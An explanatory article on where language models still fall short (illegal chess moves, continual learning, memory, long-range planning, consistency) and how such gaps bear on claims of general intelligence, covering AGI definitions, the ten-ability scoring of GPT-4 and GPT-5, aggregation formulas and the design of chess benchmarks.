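# Gaps in language models' planning, learning, memory and consistency as tests of general intelligence

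## What the gaps are and why people cite them

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all run on such models. By 2025 the best of them could solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the world's strongest secondary-school students, at gold-medal standard. A year later, models from the same companies still made illegal chess moves. Such a gap is an ability that people have but that a given AI system, under stated conditions, lacks or shows only unreliably. Researchers and company leaders cite gaps as evidence about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the breadth of human cognitive ability, though definitions differ.

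Google's Gemini models have shown both advanced ability and basic errors. In August 2025 Logan Kilpatrick of Google announced that subscribers could now use Gemini Deep Think, the model that had won IMO gold. He later corrected this, saying that subscribers were getting a faster variation, while a group of mathematicians got the full model (Willison, 2025). In July 2026 a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ranked first for playing strength on a chess leaderboard for language models but still made illegal moves. The figures come from *ChessBench* (2026), a write-up of the leaderboard by the chatbot Claude, and its numbers are more trustworthy than its conclusions. The leaderboard's "coherence" score multiplies the share of a model's moves that are legal by the share of its games that contain no illegal move. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.81. Neither factor can exceed 1, so at most 19% of its games contained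 an illegal move. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 0.915. These results predate GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026.

The medal and the illegal moves therefore came from different models, a detail that short versions of the contrast omit. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, has made the comparison about the technology as a whole. In an interview that Versolexis transcribed, given while he was the laboratory's chief executive, he said it was surprising that these systems could win IMO medals but could not yet play decent chess.

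### How a released model works

A model's abilities depend on its weights, a very large collection of numbers that training sets. In the first phase, the training software feeds the model text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The software then adjusts the weights slightly to give the actual next token a higher probability. If θ stands for the weights and x₁, x₂, x₃, … for the tokens, this phase searches for a θ that minimizes the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ) over the training text. Later phases adjust θ further, using people's ratings of answers or tasks whose answers software can check.

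Then the developer releases the model, and normally θ stops changing. Hassabis called this "frozen", as The Tribune reported in *Today's AI cannot make long-term coherent plans* (2026). After release, requests differ mainly in x, the model's input text. The model computes probabilities for the next token, software picks a token and appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. The text a model can take into account at one time is its context window, which has a maximum length in tokens.

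A released model can still learn in one sense. If a user gives it a few sentences in an invented code with their translations, it will often translate the next one correctly. This is called in-context learning, which means that the model does a task better because of material in the context window, while θ stays the same. The skill is gone in a new conversation that doesn't include the examples.

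A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The steps enter the context window like any other text, so later steps can build on earlier ones. In chess, such a model can write down where the pieces stand, try a move, and work out the opponent's reply before choosing what to play. Writing this out takes many tokens, and Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), a test of 100 positions that each have a single best move, allows a model up to a million output tokens per position.

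The last component is the harness, or scaffold, which is the software around a model that feeds it inputs, carries out its actions and manages its notes and tools. The chess test ChessBenchLLM has a simple harness. On each turn, it gives the model the position in a standard notation, the same board drawn in text characters, the moves so far, the opponent's last move and any of the model's own earlier reasoning. If the model replies with an illegal move, the harness reports the error and allows one retry, but a second illegal move loses the game.

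Small changes to a harness can change a model's score a lot even when the weights stay the same, so a published failure reflects both the model and the harness. *ChessBench* reports that Claude Opus (version not given) produced legal moves 8% of the time unaided and 73% of the time when given a list of the legal moves.

Harnesses can also substitute for abilities that the weights lack. An assistant that recalls last week's conversation usually does so because software saved notes and put them back into the context window. In the Korean transcript of an April 2026 interview, OKKY's *딥마인드 Demis Hassabis가 말하는 Agent, Memory, 과학의 미래*, Garry Tan of the start-up funder Y Combinator describes this way of handling memory as a stopgap, and Hassabis agrees. According to Sequoia Capital's *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick*, Kilpatrick expects models to absorb such scaffolding and run it themselves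 within roughly a year.

### The gaps, with an example of each

The oldest complaint is that language models play chess badly. Soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people matched it against Stockfish, a leading chess engine, and it made many elementary blunders and illegal moves, as The Spectator recalled in August 2025. Sliding a bishop through a pawn is illegal, whereas leaving the queen where the opponent can take it for nothing is a blunder, which people make all the time. Chess suits researchers because software can check every move exactly. Liu, He and colleagues, who ran 13 models through more than 800 games in *ChessArena*, add that it requires strategic reasoning, strict adherence to rules and the ability to keep track of a complicated, changing position.

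Chess also serves as a small stand-in for planning in general. In Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, Hassabis's example of a long plan is a person who spends four years on a degree to have a better job in ten years. He thinks current systems can plan over short periods but can't make long plans like this one.

The gap in learning from few examples shows up in unfamiliar games. A person given a puzzle game without instructions will press some keys, see which block moves, and often work out the rule within minutes. A system with this gap needs many more attempts, or keeps repeating moves that have already failed.

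Continual learning means gaining lasting knowledge or skill from experience after release, without losing earlier abilities. Suppose an AI office assistant files an invoice wrongly on Monday and an employee explains the firm's procedure. A new human colleague would remember the correction, but a model with fixed weights may file invoices correctly for the rest of that conversation and then repeat the mistake in a new one on Tuesday, unless the software around the model has carried the correction over.

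Memory overlaps with this but is a separate problem, since a system could recall every note perfectly and never get better with practice. For example, a user mentions a nut allergy at the start of a long conversation about a dinner party, and the model's final menu includes almonds. The allergy may still be in the context window, but the model failed to use it. A longer window does not by itself fix that. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that he would rather have more efficient windows that keep only what is important, as he says the brain does.

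The most obvious gap is in consistency. A model answers 45 − 17 correctly but gets the same subtraction wrong in a word problem about passengers on a bus.

### Hassabis's lists of what is missing

Hassabis has named these gaps in public several times, and other people's accounts of what AGI still needs often start from what he said. Three occasions in 2026, when he was chief executive of Google DeepMind, matter most. The first was the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, where Kantrowitz interviewed him and Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reported on a talk that Google sponsored. The second was the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 18 February. The third was Tan's interview, published on 29 April as Y Combinator's *How to Achieve Artificial General Intelligence* (2026).

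| Occasion | Abilities he named as missing or unsolved | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Davos, January 2026 | Continual learning; better memory; longer or more efficient context windows; better long-term reasoning and planning | Kantrowitz |
| Davos, January 2026 | Learning from a few examples; continual learning; better long-term memory; better reasoning and planning | Kahn |
| New Delhi, 18 February 2026 | Continual learning; coherent long-term plans; consistency | The Tribune |
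| Y Combinator, April 2026 | Continual learning; long-term reasoning; some aspects of memory; consistency | Y Combinator, OKKY |

Continual learning and some form of long-range reasoning or planning appear in every list. The other items vary, so the lists look more like answers in conversation than a fixed specification, and an item's absence from one list is weak evidence that he thought it solved. Chess is on none of the lists, and when he mentions it, he treats it as a symptom of inconsistency.

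Hassabis treats continual learning as central to general intelligence. He told Kantrowitz that the "general" refers to whether a system can learn new knowledge in any domain. On that view, a system with fixed weights lacks something close to the defining feature of AGI, however much it already knows. He added that nobody had yet worked out how to let a large model change over time as it is used.

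His view of what would close the gaps changed slightly over these months. In January he said that, if pushed, he expected to need one or two big new ideas beyond scaling up existing methods. By April, in OKKY's transcript, he put the chances of needing them at about even. He is well informed, but he also has a stake in the answer. In the January interview he described the depth of Google's research staff as an advantage in pursuing both scaling and new ideas, and emphasizing unsolved research problems favors the company with the most people working on them.

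On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet (AFP, in ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division*, 2026). He held those posts in October, when he shortened his forecast for AGI to two or three years. Tom's Guide covered that forecast in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, but its list of what was still missing came from his April interview. The list was about six months old and predated GPT-6 Astra, yet readers of an autumn article can easily take it for a description of autumn's models.

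### Jagged intelligence

In people, abilities tend to occur together. Someone with a mathematics olympiad medal can nearly always do school arithmetic, so an examiner doesn't need to test it. The same inference is unreliable for language models, which can do well at some tasks and fail at others that people find easier. This pattern is called "jagged intelligence", a phrase Hassabis credits to other people. He was already making this point in October 2025, when he contrasted Gemini's olympiad gold with its simple mistakes in high-school mathematics, as Firstpost's *'Jagged intelligence'* (2025) reported.

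In New Delhi he said that systems are good at some things and poor at others, "including sometimes the same things". This remark covers two problems. A model may be strong at algebra and weak at chess, and a user who knows this can use a chess engine instead. A model may also solve a problem in one wording and fail it in another, so passing a test is weaker evidence that it will get the next similar question right. The second problem is harder to work around because nobody knows in advance which wording will make the model fail.

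Jaggedness is judged by what humans find easy or hard. By that measure, a pocket calculator is extremely jagged, and nobody finds this surprising. Jaggedness shows that a model's abilities fit together differently from a person's. Hassabis makes the further claim that it counts against general intelligence, because he thinks a truly general system would not be uneven in this way.

### The argument from a gap to a verdict

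Most uses of a gap in debates about AGI come down to two steps:

1. General intelligence includes ability X.
2. This system lacks X.

If both premises are true, the system is not generally intelligent. The argument is valid, so any dispute must be about the premises, either of which could be false.

Whether general intelligence requires a particular ability depends on how broadly the term is defined. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that it means a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans can, up to Einstein's physics and Mozart's music. Kantrowitz objected that most people would call that superintelligence. Hassabis answered that individual humans had done these things, so a human brain can. His standard would include grandmaster chess, but one based on an ordinary adult would not. Epoch AI gave five rated players 20 of its chess puzzles each; the best two found 75% of the right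 moves and the weakest found 40%. Nobody would conclude from this that the weakest player lacked general intelligence. Epoch AI rates the broader significance of chess as low, but keeps the test because it plausibly measures planning and spatial reasoning.

Illegal moves look like better evidence, since following the rules takes no special talent. *ChessBench* assumes, without measuring people, that anyone who has learned the game would score about 1.0 for legality. ChessBenchLLM takes its forfeit for a second illegal move from the rules of FIDE, the international chess federation, which suggests that people make illegal moves too. It is still reasonable to think that competent players make them far less often than the models of July 2026 did, but a test with human players would have to establish how much less often.

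The second step fails when a test misses an ability the system has. In the first version of Epoch AI's chess puzzles, auditors found that several configurations of Claude often used up their token allowance without submitting a move. A reader of the scores could have mistaken these unfinished answers for bad chess. Version 2, from October 2026, prompts a model to continue after a cut-off and requires a move when the allowance runs out. Overall scores were broadly similar in both versions, so the flaw did not explain the general results, though it could have misrepresented particular models. *LLM CHESS* (2025) addresses a related confusion by first having each of more than 50 models play 30 games against an opponent that picks legal moves at random. If a model cannot finish even those games because it mishandles the instructions, its results are little evidence about its planning.

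The second step can also go out of date. Hassabis's January list in Kahn's report included learning from a few examples. In September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation built from unfamiliar interactive games. It also said the model had used actions more efficiently than the foundation's human baseline on 96% of the levels. OpenAI reported these figures itself, and the score is for the model together with its harness. Even so, the results make it unsafe to repeat the January statement as current without a new test.

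A subtler mistake is to change what X means between the steps. Step 1 may be convincing because X means planning, or keeping track of a changing situation, while the evidence for step 2 is that a model makes illegal chess moves. Step 1 is weak if X means chess in both steps, but if X means planning, step 2 needs evidence that the model fails at chess because it plans poorly and not because, say, it has trouble reading the board notation.

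Even when both steps hold, the conclusion applies only to one system at one date. Kahn reports that Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta to found a company working on a different approach, makes the much broader claim that language models will never reach humanlike intelligence. Hassabis, who accepts most of the same gaps, expects large models of this general kind to be a key component of AGI. A list of current failures cannot settle their disagreement, which is about what further research can add to such models.

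## Setting the standard before testing

People can agree on what a model did and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because the verdict on a gap depends on the definition of general intelligence. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that people might later see it as the model that marked the creation of AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Outside judgments differed, as Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reported. Forrester, a research and advisory firm, classed Astra as an early form of competent AGI because of its learning, collaboration and tool-building. The AGI Society, an association of researchers, held that the published evidence did not yet show AGI. Forrester's analysts conceded that the learning they saw did not outlast a session, but by their criteria this gap in continual learning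 wasn't disqualifying.

### Four definitions

OpenAI's Charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. The word "most" allows for gaps, so a system that plays terrible chess could qualify, and so could one that forgets everything overnight, if saved notes let it do the work. Failures in long-range planning matter more, because a system that needs a person to direct each step isn't highly autonomous.

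In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), AI researcher François Chollet instead proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. With enough training, a developer can get a system to play almost any known game well. On this view, a high chess rating is therefore weak evidence of intelligence, and the amount of practice behind it matters a great deal. ARC-AGI-3 applies this idea by testing systems on unfamiliar games.

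In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require an AI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Versatility means breadth and proficiency means depth, so excelling in a few areas isn't enough. They leave out physical skills and economic value, pointing out that the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind also start from human psychology. They list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions, which include planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. They propose giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample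 of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then reporting what percentage of the people each system beats on each faculty.

This is a much lower bar than Hassabis's standard of matching Einstein and Mozart. A system could beat the median adult on all ten faculties and still fall far short of his standard. Burnell and colleagues don't name a score at which a system becomes AGI, and they would want further scrutiny even of a system that scored at the 99th percentile on all ten.

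Their proposal has not yet produced an assessment of a real model, and the published profiles describe three hypothetical systems. The authors think existing tests cover learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition poorly. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, which announced the paper, Google invited researchers to build tests in a hackathon on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions.

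The four definitions treat the same gap differently. Suppose a system retains nothing from one conversation to the next:

| Definition | What it asks for | What the missing memory would mean |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Autonomous performance better than humans' at most economically valuable work | A problem only where the work suffers |
| Chollet | Efficient acquisition of new skills | A problem if the system must learn the same skill again |
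| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult's abilities in ten areas | Not AGI, however good the rest |
| Burnell and colleagues | A position among adults on each of ten faculties | A low position on memory, unless other parts of the system make up for it |

### Ten abilities at 10% each

The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues has the most detailed published scores of the four. They took their ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many tests and using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. It places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as memory and visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

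Each of the ten abilities contributes up to 10 percentage points to the total, and 100% signifies AGI.

| Ability | Examples of the tests | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense; US Advanced Placement exams; current affairs and popular culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Counting letters; questions on long documents; essays; finding typos | 6 | 10 |
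| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Logic questions; visual patterns; other people's beliefs; planning; hidden rules | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reordering short lists; comparing sounds or images; questions about a film | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall in a new session, typically after 48 hours' worth of other experience | 0 | 0 |
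| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing ideas in 60 seconds; avoiding invented facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognizing and generating images; rotating shapes mentally; mazes | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech; natural conversation; rhythm; pitch | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Timed reading, writing, arithmetic and reactions | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Twelve points of GPT-5's 30-point lead over GPT-4 come from visual processing, auditory processing and the parts of working memory that use images. GPT-4, as Hendrycks and colleagues scored it, could not process images or sound at all. Reasoning contributes another 7 points and mathematics 6. Storage, retrieval and speed contribute nothing.

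Many of the points depend on a threshold. A model gets two points for deduction if it answers 86% of a set of logic questions correctly, which the authors give as the human level. It gets four points for avoiding hallucinations (invented facts) if it hallucinates on fewer than 5% of a set of short factual questions, with web search off. A model that hallucinates on 6% of them gets zero, the same as one that hallucinates on 60%. GPT-5 may likewise have some visual reasoning ability despite its score of zero, since the two points require proficiency at every kind of task in that group.

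The zero for long-term memory storage is harder to dismiss. Testers had to switch off external tools and start a new session, so that the model couldn't reread the original material in its context window. Both models scored zero for linking new facts, remembering stories or events, and reproducing material exactly. This is unsurprising, because the models' weights are fixed. Hendrycks and colleagues don't accept a very long context window as a substitute. They call it a "capability contortion", a strength that people use to cover for a weakness, and argue that it becomes impractical when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated material.

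The framework gives very different weights to the gaps in Hassabis's lists. Storage is worth 10 points and planning 1. GPT-5 earned the planning point, which requires at least 90% on two sets of problems. One set involves everyday scheduling, such as fitting a 14-day trip to three cities around the available flights and a friend's dates. The other involves stacking blocks in a required order. Passing them shows little about whether a model could pursue a goal for four years, like the student working toward a degree in Hassabis's example. Sorting cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning is also worth 1 point, which GPT-5 did not get. Neither chess nor consistency has its own points, although the authors advise rewording questions to check that a model hasn't memorized them.

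A score of 57% does not directly measure the models of late 2026. In August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and no score for a newer model has turned up elsewhere. Anyone can score a newer model, since the framework describes tasks and lets graders use the best tests available. But this freedom means two careful graders could give the same model different totals.

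Adam Khoja, one of the authors, gave a 50% chance that a model would score at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance that one would by the end of 2030, according to ZDNet Korea's *범용 인공지능, 2028년에 온다*. A model that stores nothing cannot score above 90%, so reaching 95% would require at least half of the storage points. According to the same report, the researchers thought continual learning was the only missing ability that needed a research breakthrough, and expected ordinary research and engineering to deal with the rest.

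### How a total can hide a zero

The overall score is an arithmetic mean. If s₁, …, s₁₀ are a system's scores on the ten abilities, each as a percentage of full marks, the total is

(s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 10.

A system with nine perfect scores and one zero averages 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss such a system, one with no long-term storage, and say that a form of amnesia would severely limit it. They therefore recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total. They also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, which is a good argument against the average they use.

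A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root:

(s₁ × s₂ × … × s₁₀)^(1/10).

A zero on any one ability makes the product zero, so the same system scores 0%. The choice between the two formulas depends on whether a strength can make up for a weakness. An excellent vocabulary may partly compensate for slow reading, but it won't help anyone remember what a customer said yesterday.

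Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise that uses a whole family of averages:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p).

Mₚ is the arithmetic mean when p = 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and is the harmonic mean when p = −1. The harmonic mean penalizes low scores even more than the geometric mean does. Fourati averages Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%. He starts from an arithmetic mean of 58% for GPT-5, one point more than Hendrycks and colleagues now give. The system with nine perfect scores and a zero would get about 38%.

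Fourati's geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 depends on how he handles its storage score of zero. A single zero would make the whole mean zero, so his formula replaces it with one millionth. If he had used a number a thousand times smaller, the 16% would have halved. The 24% is less sensitive to this choice. He also observes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak support for the 24% figure, because a share of puzzles solved and a share of human ability are different scales, and there is no reason to expect them to match.

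Formulas that heavily penalize zeros also depend a lot on how the researcher divides cognition into abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues separate storing memories from retrieving them. If they had treated long-term memory as one ability, GPT-5 would have scored 20% on it, and the geometric mean of the resulting nine scores would be about 54% instead of zero, with no change to the model. Fourati's appendix shows the effect in the other direction. When he takes an unweighted geometric mean of the tests within on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5's score for that ability falls from 70% to about 5%, because the model scored zero on the card-sorting test.

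The theory also doesn't settle how to weight the ten abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted them equally to favor breadth and to avoid assuming which abilities matter most in a machine, but they accept that other weights could be reasonable. If storage counted for 20% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score about 51%. The weights within the ten abilities are far from equal, and some are hard to defend. For example, planning counts for as much as sketching many different paths across a grid of dots in a minute. The total doesn't show whether a particular gap exists, so a reader looking for one needs the score for that ability.

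### Human tests given to machines

A deeper objection is that tests designed for people may measure something else in a machine. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that standardized tests are repeatable but not necessarily valid for AI systems. They also need construct validity, which means that a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure, and measurement invariance, which means that the same score reflects the same level of that ability in people and machines.

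Repeating a short list of words tests a person's memory because the words are gone once the examiner has said them. A language model can copy them from its context window. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for working memory with text, but that doesn't mean their memory is like that of a person with the same marks.

Adding up the scores raises a similar problem. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists infer a general factor of intelligence from that pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) remarks that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without drawing on this literature, although it already contains a definition of it. The sum of one machine's ten scores is a different quantity from a factor inferred from correlations among many people's scores. Hendrycks and colleagues concede part of this, saying that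 on-the-spot reasoning predicts how well people do on other tests but that the correlation may not hold for AI.

*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) goes further and asks whether applying CHC theory to language models at all is a category error. It hypothesizes that models' scores on human tests will be only weakly related to their actual performance, and that the mismatch will be worse for stronger models.

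These objections cast more doubt on the 57% figure than on the individual failures. An assistant that can't recall yesterday's conversation has a practical limitation whether or not CHC theory applies to machines. But inferring anything about untested abilities from that failure, or from a high mark elsewhere, is doubtful. Burnell and colleagues expect some parts of human cognition to prove irrelevant to AI systems, and say that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to performance in real work.

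### What a gap claim must fix in advance

The claim that language models can't plan is too vague to test, because nobody can say what result would refute it. If a model succeeds at one kind of planning, the claim's defenders can always demand a harder kind. A testable claim specifies five things before anyone sees the results.

**The ability.** The claim has to name the tasks that will be used to test the ability, preferably several of different kinds. GPT-5's success with itineraries and blocks refutes the claim that it can't plan a trip, but leaves open whether it can plan a chess attack or a research project. An untested ability is also different from a missing one, as the AGI Society noted in its review of Astra.

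**The system.** A claim may be about a bare model or a model with tools, and the difference can be large. Diario TI reported that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that also preserved its internal reasoning between requests. Burnell and colleagues favor testing the whole system, including built-in tools, because that is what people use and because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together. They admit that this is like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Some tools also defeat the purpose of a test. For example, a history quiz no longer measures a system's memory if the system can look up dates online. People compared with the system should have the same tools.

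"Human level" could mean the level of the median adult, a graduate or an expert. Hendrycks and colleagues refer to a well-educated adult, but some of the scores they require are higher than that suggests. Top grades in Advanced Placement exams often put a student in about the top fifth of those who take them, and full marks for finding visual patterns require the 90th percentile. They say that a score of 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything tested. Their tables give totals for two models and none for people, but a typical graduate might well score below 100%.

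**The budget** covers time, tokens, money and the number of attempts. GPT-5 often takes a long time to answer in its "thinking" mode, so extra reasoning that helps it solve a hard problem can lower its score on a speed test. The budget also covers the number of runs. Burnell and colleagues warn that the same system can give wildly different results when it repeats a task, especially one with many steps. Basing a claim on the worst run is as misleading as basing it on the best.

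The pass mark should be set before testing and include a margin for chance. Otherwise, a critic can call a score of 89% a failure and a developer can call it near-perfect, each using a standard chosen after seeing the result.

For example, a tester might take a named version of the office assistant that files invoices wrongly, with note-saving on and web search off, and correct one mistake on Monday. On Tuesday, the assistant files 20 invoices of the same kind in a new conversation. The tester repeats this trial 50 times, using a fresh copy of the assistant each time, and gives 50 newly hired clerks the same correction, the same written notes and the same time per invoice. The tester can claim a gap if the assistant applies the correction at least 10 percentage points less often than the clerks, on average, and the difference is too large to put down to chance. Turning note-saving off would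 make this a test of a different system, and the clerks would then have to work without their notes.

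## Measuring how well a language model plays chess

Every chess game has a result, and software can check every move, but a tester still has to decide whether to have the model play whole games or answer questions about single positions, how to present the board, whether to list the legal moves, how many retries to allow after an illegal move, which opponents to use, and how much thinking time to allow. Some of these choices change a model's rating by hundreds of points.

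### Whole games and single positions

Single positions are easy to test because a model can usually answer in one reply. *ChessQA* (2025) contains questions about where the pieces stand, patterns such as pins and forks, short tactics, who is winning, and which written comment fits a position. A test like this can show which kinds of question a model gets wrong, but not whether it would keep finding reasonable moves for a whole game and then win from a clearly winning position.

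The two kinds of test gave very different results for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024) reports that it solved 501 of 1,000 puzzles and answered 127 with illegal moves, and converts this result into a rating of 1790, respectable for a club player. In *LLM CHESS*, the same version played 60 full games against a program that picks legal moves at random. It scored 40%, counting each draw as half a win, and 80% of the games were draws that ran to the move limit. These figures imply that GPT-4o won no games and that the random mover checkmated it seven times. A rating computed from puzzles can therefore badly misstate how well a model plays full games.

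### What the model gets to see

In *LLM CHESS*, the model starts each turn knowing only that it plays black and has to move. It can request the board, request a list of legal moves, or submit a move. It doesn't see earlier moves, because the researchers reasoned that a chess engine can choose a move from the position alone.

They then varied this set-up for two small reasoning models, xAI's Grok 3 Mini and OpenAI's o4-mini, both at a low reasoning setting. They ran 30 games against the random mover for each version. In the table, FEN is a standard one-line code for a position that also records whose turn it is and who may still castle.

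| Set-up | Grok 3 Mini score | o4-mini score |
|---|---|---|
| Default: board drawn in chess symbols and legal moves, both on request | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Default, but with the board in FEN | 63.3% | 95.0% |
| Board in FEN, no list of legal moves | 36.7% | 86.7% |
| Board and legal moves already in the prompt | 71.7% | 96.7% |
| Default plus all earlier moves | 75.0% | 76.7% |

With 30 games, chance can move a score of 73% by up to about 16 points either way, so it could explain many of the differences in the table, though it is less likely to explain the larger ones. Switching from chess symbols to FEN raised o4-mini's score by 22 points but made almost no difference to Grok 3 Mini's, so a tester who had tried only Grok would have concluded that the format didn't matter.

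Removing the list of legal moves lowered Grok 3 Mini's score by 27 points. It lowered o4-mini's score by 8 points when both runs used FEN, a difference that could be chance. *LLM CHESS* reports in its main text that removing the list helped o4-mini, but it compares a FEN run without the list to a run with the default board.

Showing the earlier moves hardly changed o4-mini's score, but its blunders fell from 11.2% of moves to 1.6%. *LLM CHESS* defines a blunder as a move that lowers the player's estimated chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. The estimate starts from the engine Stockfish's evaluation of the position, c, in hundredths of a pawn:

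chance of winning = 100% / (1 + e^(−0.00368208c)).

In an equal position c is 0 and the chance is 50%. Losing a rook (worth roughly 500) for nothing cuts the chance to about 14%, which the paper counts as a blunder. Losing a knight (roughly 300) cuts it to about 25%, which the paper counts only as a "mistake". Measures like this detect changes in the quality of play that the results of a few dozen games would not show.

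The penalty for an illegal move also varies. In *LLM CHESS*, a model loses after three unusable replies to the same request or after ten exchanges without a move. Only 38% of the errors that the researchers counted across 76 models were illegal moves. The other 62% were replies that the software couldn't interpret as any of the three permitted actions, so the rules also penalize failures to follow instructions, which reveal very little about how well a model plays chess.

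### Playing against a random mover

An opponent that plays random moves is a useful test because almost anyone who has learned chess can beat it. The December 2025 paper reports on 44 models that scored above zero against it. The 15 reasoning models won 45.4% of their games on average, and the other 29 won 0.7%. The best model, OpenAI's o3 at its medium setting, won all 30 of its games.

The 0.7% mostly reflects unfinished games. The models without reasoning lost 71.9% of their games by breaking the rules of the exchange and only 2.8% by checkmate. When they followed those rules to the end of a game, they nearly always drew. The averages leave out another 35 models that never completed a game and scored zero, so the typical model of that period did even worse than these figures suggest.

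### From results to a rating

Once a model beats the random mover reliably, the tester needs a stronger opponent and a scale. Most chess tests use the Elo rating, a number for playing strength from which anyone can compute the expected score between two players in the same pool. If a model has rating R and its opponent has rating Rᵢ, the model's expected score per game, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth ½, is

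E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rᵢ − R)/400)).

Equal ratings give an expected score of ½, and a lead of 400 points gives about 0.91. To rate a model, *LLM CHESS* keeps the opponents' ratings fixed and finds the rating R at which the model's expected total score equals its actual total.

Suppose a model scores 15 points from 30 games against an engine rated 750. Half the points means equal strength, so R is 750. The standard error is

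400 / (ln 10 × √(30 × ½ × ½)) ≈ 63 points,

and 1.96 times that gives a 95% interval of about 124 points either way, from 626 to 874. Halving the interval would take four times as many games. A model that wins or loses every game gets no finite rating at all, which is why the *LLM Chess Leaderboard*, the benchmark's public ranking, leaves the rating blank in such cases. *LLM CHESS* also adds 35 points to each result, because the models always play black and white has a small advantage.

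*LLM CHESS* uses Komodo's Dragon 1 engine, whose 25 skill levels have estimated ratings on the chess.com scale. Level 1 is rated about 250, and each further level adds 125. Playing against six of these levels, o3 at its low setting earned a rating of about 758. No other model in this part of the study scored above the average chess.com player's rating of 611.

A single rating of 758 describes o3's play poorly. Before the 35-point correction, the rating is 723, and a player of that strength should score about 94% against level 1 of the engine and 46% against level 5. o3 did worse than expected against level 1, scoring 82%, and much better against level 5, scoring 72%. Either the engine's levels are not spaced as advertised or o3's failures depended little on the strength of its opponent.

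### Time to think

The reasoning budget can affect the score more than any of this. Against the random mover, raising a model's reasoning setting from low to high added up to 20 points to its percentage score. But longer reasoning also ran into the software's ten-minute limit. At its high setting, o4-mini timed out in 6 of 33 games against level 1 of the engine. *LLM CHESS* says that such games counted as losses, but its totals for o4-mini match those with the timeouts removed. Including the six losses would lower o4-mini's listed score against level 1 from 61% to 50%. Whether running out of time is a chess failure is debatable, but testers should make clear how they counted timeouts in the published score.

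### From the 2025 tournament to 2026

In August 2025 Google opened the Kaggle Game Arena, a platform on which AI models play games against each other, with a chess exhibition for eight models. OpenAI's o3 beat Grok 4 in the final, and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat o4-mini 3.5–0.5 in the match for third place, according to the chess.com report *OpenAI's o3 Crushes Grok 4 In Final*. The other four models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4 Opus, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, according to Chessdom. The models worked from text alone, without tools or software to screen their moves.

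A knockout is a poor way to rank players, because one bad match eliminates a competitor. The organizers therefore also ran a competition in which every model played every other. In *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, Google promised more than a hundred matches for each pair, while the organizers' statement in Chessdom gives the number as 40 or more. A chess columnist for The Spectator called the standard of language models' play "woeful" that summer, though he noted that most games now ended in checkmate rather than disqualification.

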